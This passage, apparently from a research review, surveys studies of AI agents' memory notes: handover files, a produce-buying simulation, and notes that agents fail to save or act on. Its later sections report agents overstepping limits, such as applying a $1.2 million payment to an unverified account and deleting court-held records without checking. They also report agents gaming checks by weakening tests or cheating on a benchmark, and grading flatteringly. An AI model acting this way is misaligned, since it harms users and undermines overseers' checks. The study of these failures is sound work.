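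OpenAI's advice for Codex also puts the record in the repository. In its course on building harnesses, walkinglabs summarises OpenAI's position as treating the repository as an "operational record" in which every operation leaves traceable evidence. The course adds that a handover should include test results. Without them, a new session has to rerun all the tests to learn which ones fail.

A poor note does less harm in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, because the service stores a complete log of events outside the context window. Claude can fetch parts of this log, such as the events just before a particular action, to recover details that a summary omits. However, it must first recognize that something may be missing, which Sonnet 4.5 failed to do when it relied on its own notes in Devin.

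### What the progress file adds

Anthropic credits its November harness with better results, but as ZenML notes, the post gives no quantitative measures of success. The harness also introduced several changes at once, including the feature list, the rule of one feature per session, browser testing, the setup script and the log, claude-progress.txt. The feature list is more likely than the log to have stopped agents from declaring the project finished too early, and the setup script is more likely to have reduced wasted time at the start of a session. Either could have produced much of the improvement without the log.

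The comparison in Anthropic's March 2026 post doesn't isolate the effect of the log either. Given the same one-sentence request, a single agent and a larger harness each built a program for making retro video games. In the single agent's version, the game didn't respond to the player's input. The harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. The post attributes much of the difference to the harness's separate planner and an evaluator that tried out the app.

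Anthropic then tried to simplify this harness. Its first attempt cut so much that the results got worse and Anthropic couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so it began removing one component at a time. With Opus 4.6, it could stop dividing the work into short sprints, but when it removed the planner, the agent built an app with fewer features. The agents still communicated through files in the simplified version, so these trials don't test what happens without a written record.

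Researchers could test the progress file the same way, by giving two groups of runs the same half-built project, feature list, setup script and Git history, but removing claude-progress.txt from one group. They could then compare how many features each group finished, how many tokens a session used before its first useful change, and how often sessions repeated an approach that had already failed.

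If the file mostly repeats the commits, removing it should have little effect on any of these measures. The result would depend heavily on the project. In a simple web app, agents may try few approaches that fail, so removing the file would make little difference. The test would need to include some projects where an agent in an early session tries a promising approach, takes a long time to discover that it fails, and leaves no trace of it in the code.

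## When do agents fail to write a note, or write it and not act on it?

Agents sometimes fail to save a note because a tool rejects it, and they often save a correct note without acting on it. The most detailed evidence of both comes from a simulation in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), in which 16 models ran a wholesale business for 90 mornings with only a notebook to carry what they had learned from one morning to the next. It is less clear how often agents choose not to write a note they should have written, because few experiments leave that choice to the agent and also measure how much the missing note would have helped.

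### A business run from a notebook

In the simulation, called SMB Bench, a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler. Each morning starts a new session, and the model receives a status report and its notebook, which can hold 32,000 bytes of text, or roughly 5,000 words. It can search the sales and delivery records, order from suppliers and edit the notebook before it ends the day. Because the simulation supplies the notebook every morning, a model that ignores a note is unlikely to have done so because the note wasn't loaded.

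Notes matter here because many decisions have delayed effects. Sales records understate demand when a product runs out, because they omit the shoppers who left with nothing. If a product sold 9,000 grams on a day when it was out of stock for 8 of the 16 opening hours, demand was probably closer to 18,000 grams. In some versions of the simulation, a restaurant that receives less than it ordered orders less in the following weeks. The buyer can prevent this by switching on protection for that customer, which makes the simulator buy any missing goods at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

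Each of the six businesses comes in three versions: a normal quarter, one in which short deliveries drive customers away, and one that adds a supplier who becomes unreliable from Day 21. Every model attempted every version three times, and 859 of the 864 runs produced a valid score. Only three models earned more on average than the $6,412 per quarter made by a fixed buying rule that keeps no notes. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, made $7,749, and GPT-6 Luna, the weakest, lost $8,667. The researchers examined behaviour more closely in 485 runs by nine of the models.

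### Notes that the tool refused

The notebook tool accepted at most 4,000 bytes per write, an eighth of the notebook's capacity. When a model sent more, the tool returned an error with instructions to write the first part and append the rest. Most models did this and successfully replaced 91% to 100% of their refused writes the same day. Gemini 4 Argon replaced only 44% of its 1,949 refused writes the same day, leaving almost 1,100, or about 20 per run, unreplaced.

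Gemini 4 Argon tended to rewrite its entire notebook in one call. This works while the notebook is short, but every such call is refused once the notebook has grown past 4,000 bytes. The next session starts from the old notebook with no record of the refusal, so the model can easily repeat the mistake. In 15 of its 54 runs, the model went 40 or more days in a row without saving a note, and in those runs it scored far below its average on the same tasks.

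In these runs, the model wrote notes and tried to save them, but the tool returned an error. The model didn't correct it, even though the tool had also returned instructions for doing so. The missing notes therefore aren't evidence that the model was unwilling to write. Telling such a model to write more notes might only produce more failed writes. A harness could split long text automatically, or begin the next session with a warning that the last write failed.

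A 40-day gap in the finished notebook looks the same whether the model tried to save a note every morning or never tried, so researchers need the record of tool calls to tell the two apart. The low scores also don't show exactly how much the lost notes hurt performance, because a quarter that is going badly may give a model more to write about and so lead to more refusals.

### Plans that the buyers didn't carry out

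Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases in which a model's notebook contained a numerical forecast of demand for a product. In 107 of them (79%), the model stocked less than 60% of the demand it had forecast. For example, after broccoli sold out seven days in a row, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned a "modest increase" in its forecast. But it kept ordering far less than suppliers offered, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

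The 136 cases are a tiny and possibly unusual sample. Across 485 runs, the nine models had about 19 products to consider on each of 90 mornings, or more than 800,000 decisions in total, and they may have written down forecasts mainly for products that already had problems. The audit also compares each forecast with the stock for the same product on the same morning, so a model could write a forecast and place an order that contradicted it within one session, without needing to remember anything.

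A buyer may sensibly stock less than it expects to sell, because produce spoils and cash runs out. The researchers used replays to test whether the models were wise to ignore their notes. They selected 50 cases in which a product had been out of stock for at least a quarter of the week's opening hours and GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written a note calling for more stock. Astra raised its orders in 3 of its 26 cases and Sol in 5 of its 24.

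The simulator is deterministic, so repeating the same decisions recreates the same quarter, with the same shoppers and late trucks. The researchers replayed each episode, changing only the orders to match what the note had called for. This raised the value of the quarter by an amount equal to 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. A competent buyer in this business earns a net margin of about 3% of sales, so the models gave up a large part of a normal profit by not following their own notes.

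The replay covers only two models and products with severe shortages, so it doesn't show that the forecasts in the larger audit were right. But all nine models bought less produce by weight than the fixed rule, by between 5% and 42%, and runs that bought less also earned less. Ordering too little was probably a general weakness of these models, and they identified it in their notes more often than they corrected it.

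It is hard to say why the models held back. Astra and Sol sometimes wrote a reason in their notebooks, and the researchers found 91 stocking decisions where they did. But the companies that run these models return only a summary of their reasoning, and none of the 91 summaries mentioned the reason. DeepSeek's model returns its full reasoning, which explained 43 of 45 such decisions. Some of the apparent neglect was therefore deliberate, but the summaries don't show how much for the closed models.

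### Noticing the lost customers

The nine models completed 323 quarters in which short deliveries could drive customers away. In 69 of these (21%), the model wrote in its notes or its reasoning that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. It also protected all six customers within three days in only 12 quarters (4% of the 323).

Neither figure is a simple failure rate, because a model that protected its customers from the start had no falling orders to explain. By Day 14 of the quarters that tested only customer loss, Gemini 4 Argon had protected every customer, and GPT-6 Astra had protected 94% of the products that customers ordered. The count of 12 also excludes models that acted on the fourth day or later.

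One model, Grok 4.7, accounts for much of the gap between writing and acting. It made the connection in 26 quarters but never protected all its customers within three days, while orders from the unprotected ones fell by more than 80%. The other eight models acted in time in 12 of 43 quarters (28%).

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. On Day 33 it attributed the falling orders to outside demand, and it didn't switch on protection until Day 71. An instruction to record its conclusions would only have preserved the mistake.

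In one run, Gemini 4 Argon protected two of its six customers on Day 2. By Day 10, those two customers' orders were unchanged, while orders from the other four had fallen by 40% to 50%. The model wrote down this comparison and acted on it that same morning by protecting the other four.

Such responses were too rare to show up reliably in the averages. Between Day 14 and Day 88, several models gradually protected more customers, but some also did so in normal quarters, when short deliveries had no lasting effect. None of the nine models increased its protection clearly more when customers were leaving than in normal quarters.

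### Training a model to keep its commitments

Bansal and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to handle delayed effects better. They took archived runs by other models on four of the businesses and replayed each up to a morning between Day 60 and Day 85. Qwen then continued each run from that morning four times. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it finished the quarter with more profit than the archived run, and 0 otherwise.

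The reward therefore depended on everything that happened in the rest of the quarter. In an earlier attempt, the researchers had rewarded single decisions about restocking onions. Scores on those decisions rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell, because products share trucks and cash, and each day's stock affects the next day's. (Credit assignment, the problem of connecting a reward to the decisions that earned it, comes up again in the section on training.)

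The final test used a sixth business that had not been part of the training. The trained and untrained versions each ran it for 12 quarters with identical instructions.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals of customer protection per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with losses above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognition, in the model's reasoning, that stockouts hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
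| Average result per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training barely changed how often the model recognised the problem, but it made the model's behaviour much steadier. It improved profit by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain could be due to chance, and both versions lost money. The untrained model ranked higher under the researchers' rule for choosing between versions, which they applied to a fifth business.

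The drop in reversals is weaker evidence about notes than it might seem, because the model could keep this commitment by leaving the setting alone. Both versions had instructions to protect every customer from the first day, and protection stays on until the model switches it off. In its worst quarter, the untrained version misinterpreted one order of onions and then made 31 calls to switch protection off within two days.

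The trained model still had trouble acting on notes that required new decisions every morning. It wrote in its notebooks that its main supplier was cancelling 15% to 20% of deliveries, yet that supplier's share of its orders rose from 67% to 75% after Day 21. The reliable suppliers took two days to deliver instead of one, so using them would have meant ordering earlier and holding more stock. The model relied instead on emergency purchases, which cost $11,868 per quarter. An instruction to keep no more of a product than it could sell before the price dropped probably contributed.

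### A notepad used for plans

Another simulation offers evidence about what models choose to put in a notepad. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) had teams of three agents play a survival game in which they gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Each turn starts with a fresh context containing the agent's last eight observations and actions, plus a private notepad of up to 1,000 characters. The instructions describe the notepad as the agent's only memory and tell the agent to "store what you'll need later".

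Gemini 3.1 Pro used its notepad mostly for plans, sometimes listing its actions for the next few turns one by one, and 75% of its entries contained a word such as "will" or "next". Gemma 4 31B usually wrote a one-line summary of its position and surroundings, although it was instructed not to repeat what it could already see. Both models apparently wrote few notes about failed attempts, since words about the past, such as "tried", "failed" or "earlier", appeared in only 9.0% of Gemini's entries and 6.7% of Gemma's.

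As Tessera and colleagues point out, the agents could already see their last eight turns, so they had little reason to write down a recent failure. This explanation is weaker for older failures. Gemini's games averaged more than 1,100 recorded turns, so nearly everything an agent had tried was out of view by the end. But the study didn't check whether agents repeated failures they hadn't written down.

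Counting words also misses some notes about the past. In one published example, Gemma writes that it hit stone at one location and the edge of the map at another. This entry records failed moves but contains none of the words on the researchers' list. The true share of entries about past attempts is probably higher than reported.

Writing plans in the notepad may have helped Gemini. Without the notepad, its score for coordinating with its teammates fell from 17.5% to 13.1% of the maximum, while its score on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Gemini played only ten games in each condition, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Gemma's coordination score was almost the same without a notepad (8.6% instead of 8.8%), which fits with its habit of noting things it could see anyway.

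### What a test of under-writing needs

Notes were missing or unused in both the survival game and SMB Bench, but neither shows that an agent chose to write too little. Showing that would take the kind of experiment outlined in the first section, in which a later session needs a known fact and researchers compare runs with and without a note of it. The earlier session must also have been able to save the fact, which Gemini 4 Argon often could not do once its notebook had outgrown the write limit.

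Agents can fail even with a correct note. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes a benchmark, AMemGym, in which 17 models scored between 81.6% and 96.5% when given the correct facts about the user directly. A fair test of an agent's own notes therefore compares its score using them with its score when given the correct facts, which may be well below 100%.

Researchers also have to check that the later session found the note. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of searching them on a benchmark of long conversations. Average accuracy varied by 20 percentage points with the search method and by 3 to 8 points with the writing method. The software applied a fixed writing method in each case, so the study doesn't measure how well an agent decides for itself what to save.

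An agent can also write a note and later delete it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a notebook that GPT-4o mini managed itself. The model recorded a user's preferred skincare brand, although it called the brand a "store". After a later session, a single update deleted 86 notes and left 5. Anyone who read only the final notebook would have concluded that the model never saved the brand.

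### What agents write when asked for a note

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) comes close to such a test. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the player has to discover that two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. Each player gets one attempt and then writes a note of at most 300 characters for the next player, who faces the same rules in a different starting situation. This continues through eight players.

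Liu designed the games and so knows exactly what information later players need. Liu also wrote a note for each game that states all the rules within the same 300-character limit. The table gives average scores out of 5. For players who inherited notes or kept their history, the average covers the last four attempts.

| Model | No note | Inherited note | Own full history | Designer's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
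| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 |

Every model did better with the designer's note than with the notes its predecessors wrote. Much of this difference arose because the models hadn't worked out all the rules, not because of how they wrote their notes. A single player that made all eight attempts and kept its full history also did worse than one given the designer's note. This shortfall accounts for more than two-thirds of the difference for the four weaker models and about half for Astra and Sol.

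The rest of the difference arises when one player hands over to the next. To find the cause, Liu let each writer read the full record of all earlier attempts, while the next player still received only 300 characters. Sol's score rose from 1.65 to 3.47 on the ten games where it had lost the most. On a slightly larger set of games, the share of rules stated correctly in its later notes rose from 24% to 47%. Asking writers to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, had little effect.

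According to Liu, this happens because a single attempt often shows too little to reveal a rule. The writer doesn't know which observations will matter later, so it leaves out some that do, and the next player can't combine them with its own. The details missing from Devin's notes may have had a similar cause. If so, a harness can help more by keeping the original record for the next writer than by asking for better notes.

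In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested handover notes in more realistic coding work. They interrupted an agent partway through 75 tasks and had another agent continue from the same files, with or without notes on the earlier work. This resembles the test of progress files suggested in the previous section. With notes, the second agent needed 20% to 46% fewer steps and solved 1 to 11 percentage points more of the tasks, though the gain in tasks solved was statistically significant for only one of the three models. Agents without any notes or logs needed the most steps when the first agent had already seen a test fail and changed its code in response, which supports Anthropic's advice to record failed approaches.

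Agents in both experiments were asked to write the notes. The results therefore show what agents leave out of a note and what a note can save, but not whether an agent would write one without being asked.

### When the agent can choose

*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) let coding agents decide when to use memory. Their memory tools worked, and their instruction files mentioned memory 32 times. In five runs, none of them made more than one voluntary write. In another test, the memory already held four relevant notes, but the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns. In one run, the harness placed the notes in the agent's context, and the agent did maintain its memory. It deleted a warning that its work had made obsolete and added a note about what it had completed.

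These results suggest that agents can ignore a memory tool even when their instructions encourage them to use it. But the results come from only a handful of runs, and we can't tell from the number of writes whether any particular missing note would have helped a later session.

*ProactEgoMem* (2026) comes closest to a full test of whether agents fail to save what they will need, though it uses video instead of text. Models watch first-person video of laboratory work and decide which moments to keep for later questions. The study compares their choices with frames taken at regular intervals and with an ideal selection of events. Across 36 combinations of model and task, the models' choices gave worse results than the regular frames in 22, better in 12 and equal in 2. On one task, models given the ideal selection averaged 95.4% accuracy, so they could answer most of its questions when they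 had the right evidence.

The models in that study discarded moments they later needed. The result may not carry over to written notes, which, unlike video frames, keep only what the writer thought worth mentioning.

SMB Bench could provide the missing test with written notes. Its replays can start from any morning, including one when a model had seen its customers' orders fall but hadn't written down why. Researchers could add one correct line explaining the drop to the notebook, then compare the rest of the quarter with and without it. This would test whether a correct note is enough to get the model to protect its customers. In most of the quarters where models had already worked out the cause themselves, they still didn't do so.

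## When do notes claim more than the session supported?

In their notes, Claude models often turn permission for one small task into a rule for every task. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fisac and colleagues had five Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol do harmless chores, write notes about them, and then work on simulated tasks with much higher stakes. A model judge rated 93% of the Claude models' notes about permission as broader than the user's instruction. With such notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually took dangerous steps without checking first. Overly broad wording explains only part of the unsafe behavior, because models also acted unsafely after reading the original conversation or a note that seemed narrow.

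### The scope of the session, the note and the action

An over-broad note states a rule for more situations than the original session supported. Liang and colleagues make this exact by comparing three sets of situations:

- **sc(H)**, the scope of the history: situations in which the original session justifies the behaviour
- **sc(m)**, the scope of the note: situations that the note's wording covers
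- **sc_π(m)**, the scope of the action: situations in which the agent π acts on the note

In write-time overgeneralisation, the note covers situations that the session history doesn't. For example, a user says "go ahead, no need to check with me" about one clean-up, and the agent records this permission without mentioning the clean-up. In read-time overgeneralisation, the agent acts on a note in a situation that neither the history nor the note covers.

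The paper illustrates the difference with a minimal example in which acting without asking is right in one context, c₀, and harmful in all others. A full note records the action and its context, (act, c₀), while a "gist" note records only the action, (act, ·). An agent that follows the wording exactly does no harm with the full note. With the gist note, it does harm whenever a task's context, x, is not c₀, so its rate of harmful actions is P(x ≠ c₀). If 30 of its next 1,000 tasks fall outside c₀, it does harm in those 30, even though the action was right in the session that produced the note. An agent that does harm even with the full note is overgeneralising as it reads.

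These definitions classify actions by the note's wording, but the wording may not have caused the action. An agent that follows an over-broad note might have done the same with a narrower one. Liang and colleagues therefore also gave agents the raw transcript of the original session. A transcript can't be broader than the history it records, so any unwarranted action an agent takes based on it is a read-time error.

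### From a clean-up to a payment run

In the first session of the permission experiment, a model works on one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting a stale TODO file. When it asks for confirmation, a scripted user replies with one of six phrases, such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The model then finishes the chore and writes a note with the memory tool.

The researchers then start a fresh session and load the note, the transcript or no memory. The new task is outside the scope of the original one, and the system prompt includes an instruction to be careful with irreversible actions. The right behaviour is the same with or without memory, so they can attribute any increase in unsafe actions to the note or transcript.

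In one case, Sonnet 4.6 asked before deleting some benchmark results, and the user told it to go ahead. It then wrote in its note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", gave deletions as an example, and ended with "Just proceed."

In the later session, a user asked Sonnet 4.6 to apply a payment configuration. The file showed that about $1.2 million in supplier payments would go to an unverified external account. Sonnet 4.6 applied the configuration without checking it in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without memory.

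The full test has 200 scenarios in which the agent should ask the user and 100 in which nobody is available but an optional check would reveal the problem. A model judge rated the stakes on a ten-point scale, giving the chores a median of 2 and the later scenarios a median of 9.

### What the models wrote

Depending on the Claude model, 69% to 94% of permission notes stated a standing rule for future sessions. A model judge rated the breadth of each instruction and note on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion (level 0) to general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting other people (level 4). The median was level 1 for the instructions and level 3 for the notes. Of 599 notes, 93.0% were broader than the instruction, and the average increase was 2.05 levels. Two other judge models agreed with the ratings to within one level at least 94% of the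 time. That is a lenient standard on a five-level scale, but the average increase is larger than one level.

The prompt encouraged general notes because it asked the model to keep a note about the user "to help them in future sessions", and a record of permission for one finished deletion would not do that. A user who says "you don't need to keep asking me" may also mean more than the current question. A note that the user dislikes confirmation questions during small clean-ups would have gone slightly beyond the instruction and probably been useful, but most notes went much further. A wrong guess about permission can do a lot of damage, whereas ChatGPT does little if it wrongly saves that a user likes a band.

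Requests for speed had a similar result. When the user began a task with a phrase such as "you should prioritize speed here", the judge classified 77% to 99% of the notes as standing goals, depending on the Claude model. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the priority to that task.

### What the agents did later

Across coding and everyday-life scenarios, permission notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from under 1% to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7. The notes did about as much harm in areas such as housing and education as in coding, even though all the original chores involved coding.

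The notes also led agents to skip checks they could have run without bothering anyone. Opus 4.7 wrote in one note that it should skip "the safety-check preamble" unless something was really in the way. It later applied storage rules without testing them first, and the rules deleted eleven years of correspondence that the company had to keep for a court case. This happened in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten without memory.

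Newer Claude models were less affected. In the scenarios where the agent should have asked the user, permission notes led to unsafe actions in 39% of runs with Sonnet 5, 16% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

These rates don't estimate how often the problem occurs in real use. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose it. Every later task lies outside the original context, so P(x ≠ c₀) is 1 in the terms of the minimal example. They also loaded the note automatically, and it was usually the only memory in the context. An agent that had to choose which files to open might not read a note about deletions before handling a payment.

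### Notes about kindness and rigour

Users' requests for gentler or stricter feedback also affected how models later judged the users' work. In these sessions, the user either shared bad news and asked for kindness, or complained that uncritical feedback had let mistakes through.

One user had failed an exam and wanted only kindness that evening. Opus 4.7 wrote a note to "lead with warmth and validation" when the user was venting or hurting. Later, the user submitted an unrelated probability problem with the answer 12/221 instead of 11/221. Without memory, Opus 4.7 missed the error in 2 of 10 replies. It missed the error with 9 of the 10 notes it had written after requests for kindness. The quoted note applies only when the user is upset, so its wording doesn't cover approving a wrong calculation.

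Kindness notes significantly shifted results in the user's favour in 14 of 20 comparisons. The largest effect was on taste, where all five Claude models became 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to prefer the user's weaker poem to a better one. The effect on mathematics was smaller. Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3% of errors with the notes and 22.0% without them.

Rigour notes led models to find flaws that weren't there. Without memory, the Claude models called at most 4% of a set of sound arguments flawed. With the notes, the rate rose to 64.5% for Sonnet 5 and 53.9% for Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had resisted permission notes. A user who asks for strict feedback may want it again, but a strict reviewer should still recognise a sound argument.

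A Sonnet 4.6 judge decided whether each review had claimed a flaw, and it may have counted some reviews that were only harsher in tone. The olympiad proof results don't have this problem, because the researchers compared the models' grades directly with reference grades. With rigour notes, all five models graded strong proofs lower, but by at most 0.21 on a 0-to-3 scale. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the bias than for its size.

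Models can show the same bias even when they didn't write the memory. *PersistBench* (2026) gave models memories of users' strong beliefs, identities or claimed expertise, then asked questions with objective answers. The models tended to mirror the user's bias even though nobody pressed them to agree.

### Notes about repairing tests

Liang and colleagues also tested a procedure that had been correct in every earlier session. The agent found a failing test beside a read-only code file. The code was right and the test was out of date, so the correct fix was to update the test. After ten such repairs, a typical note was an instruction to treat the read-only code as correct and fix the test.

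The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the test was right and the read-only code contained a broken safeguard. In one case, a permission check gave an unknown role administrator rights. Claude models with notes changed the test so that it no longer caught this defect in 33 of 60 sessions, compared with none of 15 without memory. Thirty of the changed tests required the unknown role to be able to delete data, so they would fail if a developer later fixed the code.

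The score depends only on the test, so it doesn't show whether the agent warned the user. In one session, Opus 4.7 weakened the test but told the user that the code had "a real security-shaped bug". The user could still act on that warning, although the automated tests would now pass.

The same notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate on ImpossibleBench from 29% to 74%, but hardly changed Fable 5's, which went from 18% to 19%. ImpossibleBench is a set of software tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The prompt tells the agent not to modify the tests.

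These figures count a run that reached the 300-message limit as not cheating. Among finished runs, the cheating rate rose with notes from 60% to 95% for Opus 4.8 and from 22% to 34% for Fable 5. The two sets of figures imply that the share of runs finished rose with notes from about 48% to 78% for Opus 4.8 and fell from about 82% to 56% for Fable 5. Notes therefore affected Fable 5 more than its overall rate suggests. Part of the increase in Opus 4.8's overall rate came from finishing more runs, perhaps because cheating let it stop sooner.

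Each model's results come from only six sequences of repair sessions, so one unusual note can change them substantially. Opus 4.8 weakened 8% of the safeguard tests with notes from five repairs, 41% with notes from ten, and 18% with notes from fifteen.

### How much of the harm comes from the wording?

If over-broad notes caused all the harm, agents that read the transcript instead should have behaved much as they did without memory. The table compares the three conditions for the 200 scenarios in which the agent should have asked the user and for the 50 broken safeguards. Results for the 200 scenarios are averaged over coding and everyday life.

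| Model | Unsafe actions: no memory | Unsafe actions: transcript | Unsafe actions: note | Weakened tests: no memory | Weakened tests: transcript | Weakened tests: note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
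| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

The note is the main cause of the broken safeguards. Only Sonnet 4.6 weakened more tests after reading transcripts than without memory. Fable 5's transcript figure is not very informative, because a safety classifier ended 91% of those sessions. A transcript shows why each old test was wrong, which may help an agent notice that the new case is different.

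Transcripts were more harmful in the permission scenarios, where Opus 4.8 did no better with them than with notes. In some scenarios, the agent had to apply a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of these runs whether it had notes or a transcript, so notes could not have caused the failures in the transcript runs.

Where notes did more harm than transcripts, something other than their scope may be the reason. A note is also short and often worded like an order, while a transcript is a long quotation from a conversation about something else.

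The judge's ratings give another reason to doubt that scope alone explains the unsafe actions. Notes rated level 2 or below led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for notes at level 4. But the median instruction was rated below level 2, so many of these narrower notes were also over-broad. Only about 42 of the 599 notes were no broader than the instruction, and Liang and colleagues don't report a separate rate of unsafe actions for them.

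One result suggests that the wording of notes matters. When the memory file already held a long profile of the user's hobbies, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules, and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. Notes that still contained a standing rule were as harmful as before, so sessions without one must have led to far fewer unsafe actions. The other Claude models showed no consistent reduction.

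GPT-5.6 Sol wrote narrower notes but still applied them too broadly. Only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, yet its notes increased unsafe actions in both kinds of scenario, in coding and in everyday life. They also increased how often it weakened tests, from 36% to 96%. After requests for speed, its notes roughly doubled unsafe actions in the everyday and coding scenarios where it should have asked, while transcripts of the same sessions had almost no effect.

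An agent can stretch a specific note to fit a new task, as Opus 4.8 did in one of its ImpossibleBench runs. The note described a recurring situation in which an update to outside code leaves a test out of date. The agent first wrote that its task, which concerned the web framework Django, was "not the small repo pattern" in its notes. After its solution failed the contradictory test, it decided that the task matched the pattern exactly and edited the test.

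### What other studies found

Other experiments also suggest that models lose the conditions attached to a lesson, especially when they rewrite their notes repeatedly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory. It kept updating a set of written lessons from these same puzzles, with the correct solutions available, and its accuracy fell to about 54%. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the detailed results show that it is the accuracy.)

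Zhang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated household that learned to pick up an object and put it somewhere, then applied the lesson to tasks where it first had to clean the object. They also compared notes on a single science task with notes that combined all the tasks so far. According to a model judge, the combined notes gained over-general entries about five times as fast.

Editing old lessons caused much of the drop in performance. On a larger set of puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it could rewrite its lessons, 64.0% when it could only add and delete them, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records instead. Merging notes to save space could therefore remove the conditions that made them safe to use.

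But raw records don't always prevent misuse. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent memories of earlier work in the same repository. On tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, raw records led to losses of 7.5% to 9.2%, compared with 6.1% to 8.3% for two systems that store condensed memories. Both systems' gains were larger, at 10.4% to 13.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute most memory-related failures to agents reusing a memory without reassessing whether it applies. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) also found coding agents applying successful patterns to tasks they didn't fit.

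A related problem is that agents can keep relying on stale notes. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information indirectly contradicts a memory, and found that a model could recognise a memory as outdated and still not apply the new fact. Agents can also make the opposite mistake and fail to use correct information. In a pilot study, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents had the correct, latest value in context in 55 test episodes but acted on it in only 30. Telling agents to trust their notes less might therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

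*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing whether it helps to state when a note applies. Its system stores each correction to a failed action with the conditions under which it applies. For example, an agent may learn to include people aged exactly 18 when a database query asks for people "at least" 18. The same correction would be wrong for a query about people "strictly above" 18.

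Removing the conditions made harmful uses more common. On ordinary tasks their share rose only from 4.2% to 6.1%, but on tasks that looked similar and needed something different, it almost tripled, from 11.8% to 34.2%. The software also used the conditions to filter out unsuitable records before the model saw them, so the experiment shows that stating and enforcing conditions helps, but not whether stating them alone would.

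### Rewriting an over-broad note

Pu and colleagues tell their model to write a condition that it can check on a new task and that could be false for a task that looks similar. Sonnet 4.6's note about confirmation has no such condition. A version that keeps one might read:

```text
Skip the confirmation question only if the user names the files to
delete and they are the user's own working files.
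Source: one session. The user said "no need to check with me" about
benchmark results in their project folder.
Before any other irreversible action, check as usual.
```

This version doesn't cover the payment run, which isn't a deletion, or the storage rules, which deleted protected correspondence rather than the user's own working files. It adds perhaps 50 tokens to each session that loads it, which is worthwhile if it prevents even one such loss.

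The new note still relies on a guess that the user would feel the same about similar deletions. A strictly accurate version would cover only the benchmark results, which no longer exist, so it would be of no use in later sessions. If the model isn't confident enough to make the guess, it shouldn't write the note.

Nobody has tested whether rewritten notes like this one make agents safer. Liang and colleagues suggest training models to record the task, the occasion and who gave permission, but they didn't try it. Such notes would probably help only partly, since agents in their study also acted unsafely after reading transcripts that contained all this information.

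Even a careful condition doesn't help if the agent doesn't check whether it holds. After a note about speed, Sonnet 4.6 changed a login system without opening its configuration, so it missed that the change would let people in without a password check whenever the identity service was slow.

Recording a question instead of an answer is one way to make the agent check the current situation. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which a control changes direction between levels. Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into the next level in all three runs. In two runs, it then changed its script so that it had to supply the direction each time, and on the following level it found the right one within a few actions. In the other run, it only corrected the stored value, which was wrong again one level later. A note about permission could similarly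 include an instruction to find out who else uses a file before deleting it.

Permission can also end while the note remains, for example when the user leaves the project or the folder becomes shared. Ding and colleagues call the gradual spread of permission from one purpose to another "privilege drift," and they found almost no systems that could withdraw permission or let it expire. Adding a date to the note would help only if the agent or the harness acted on it.

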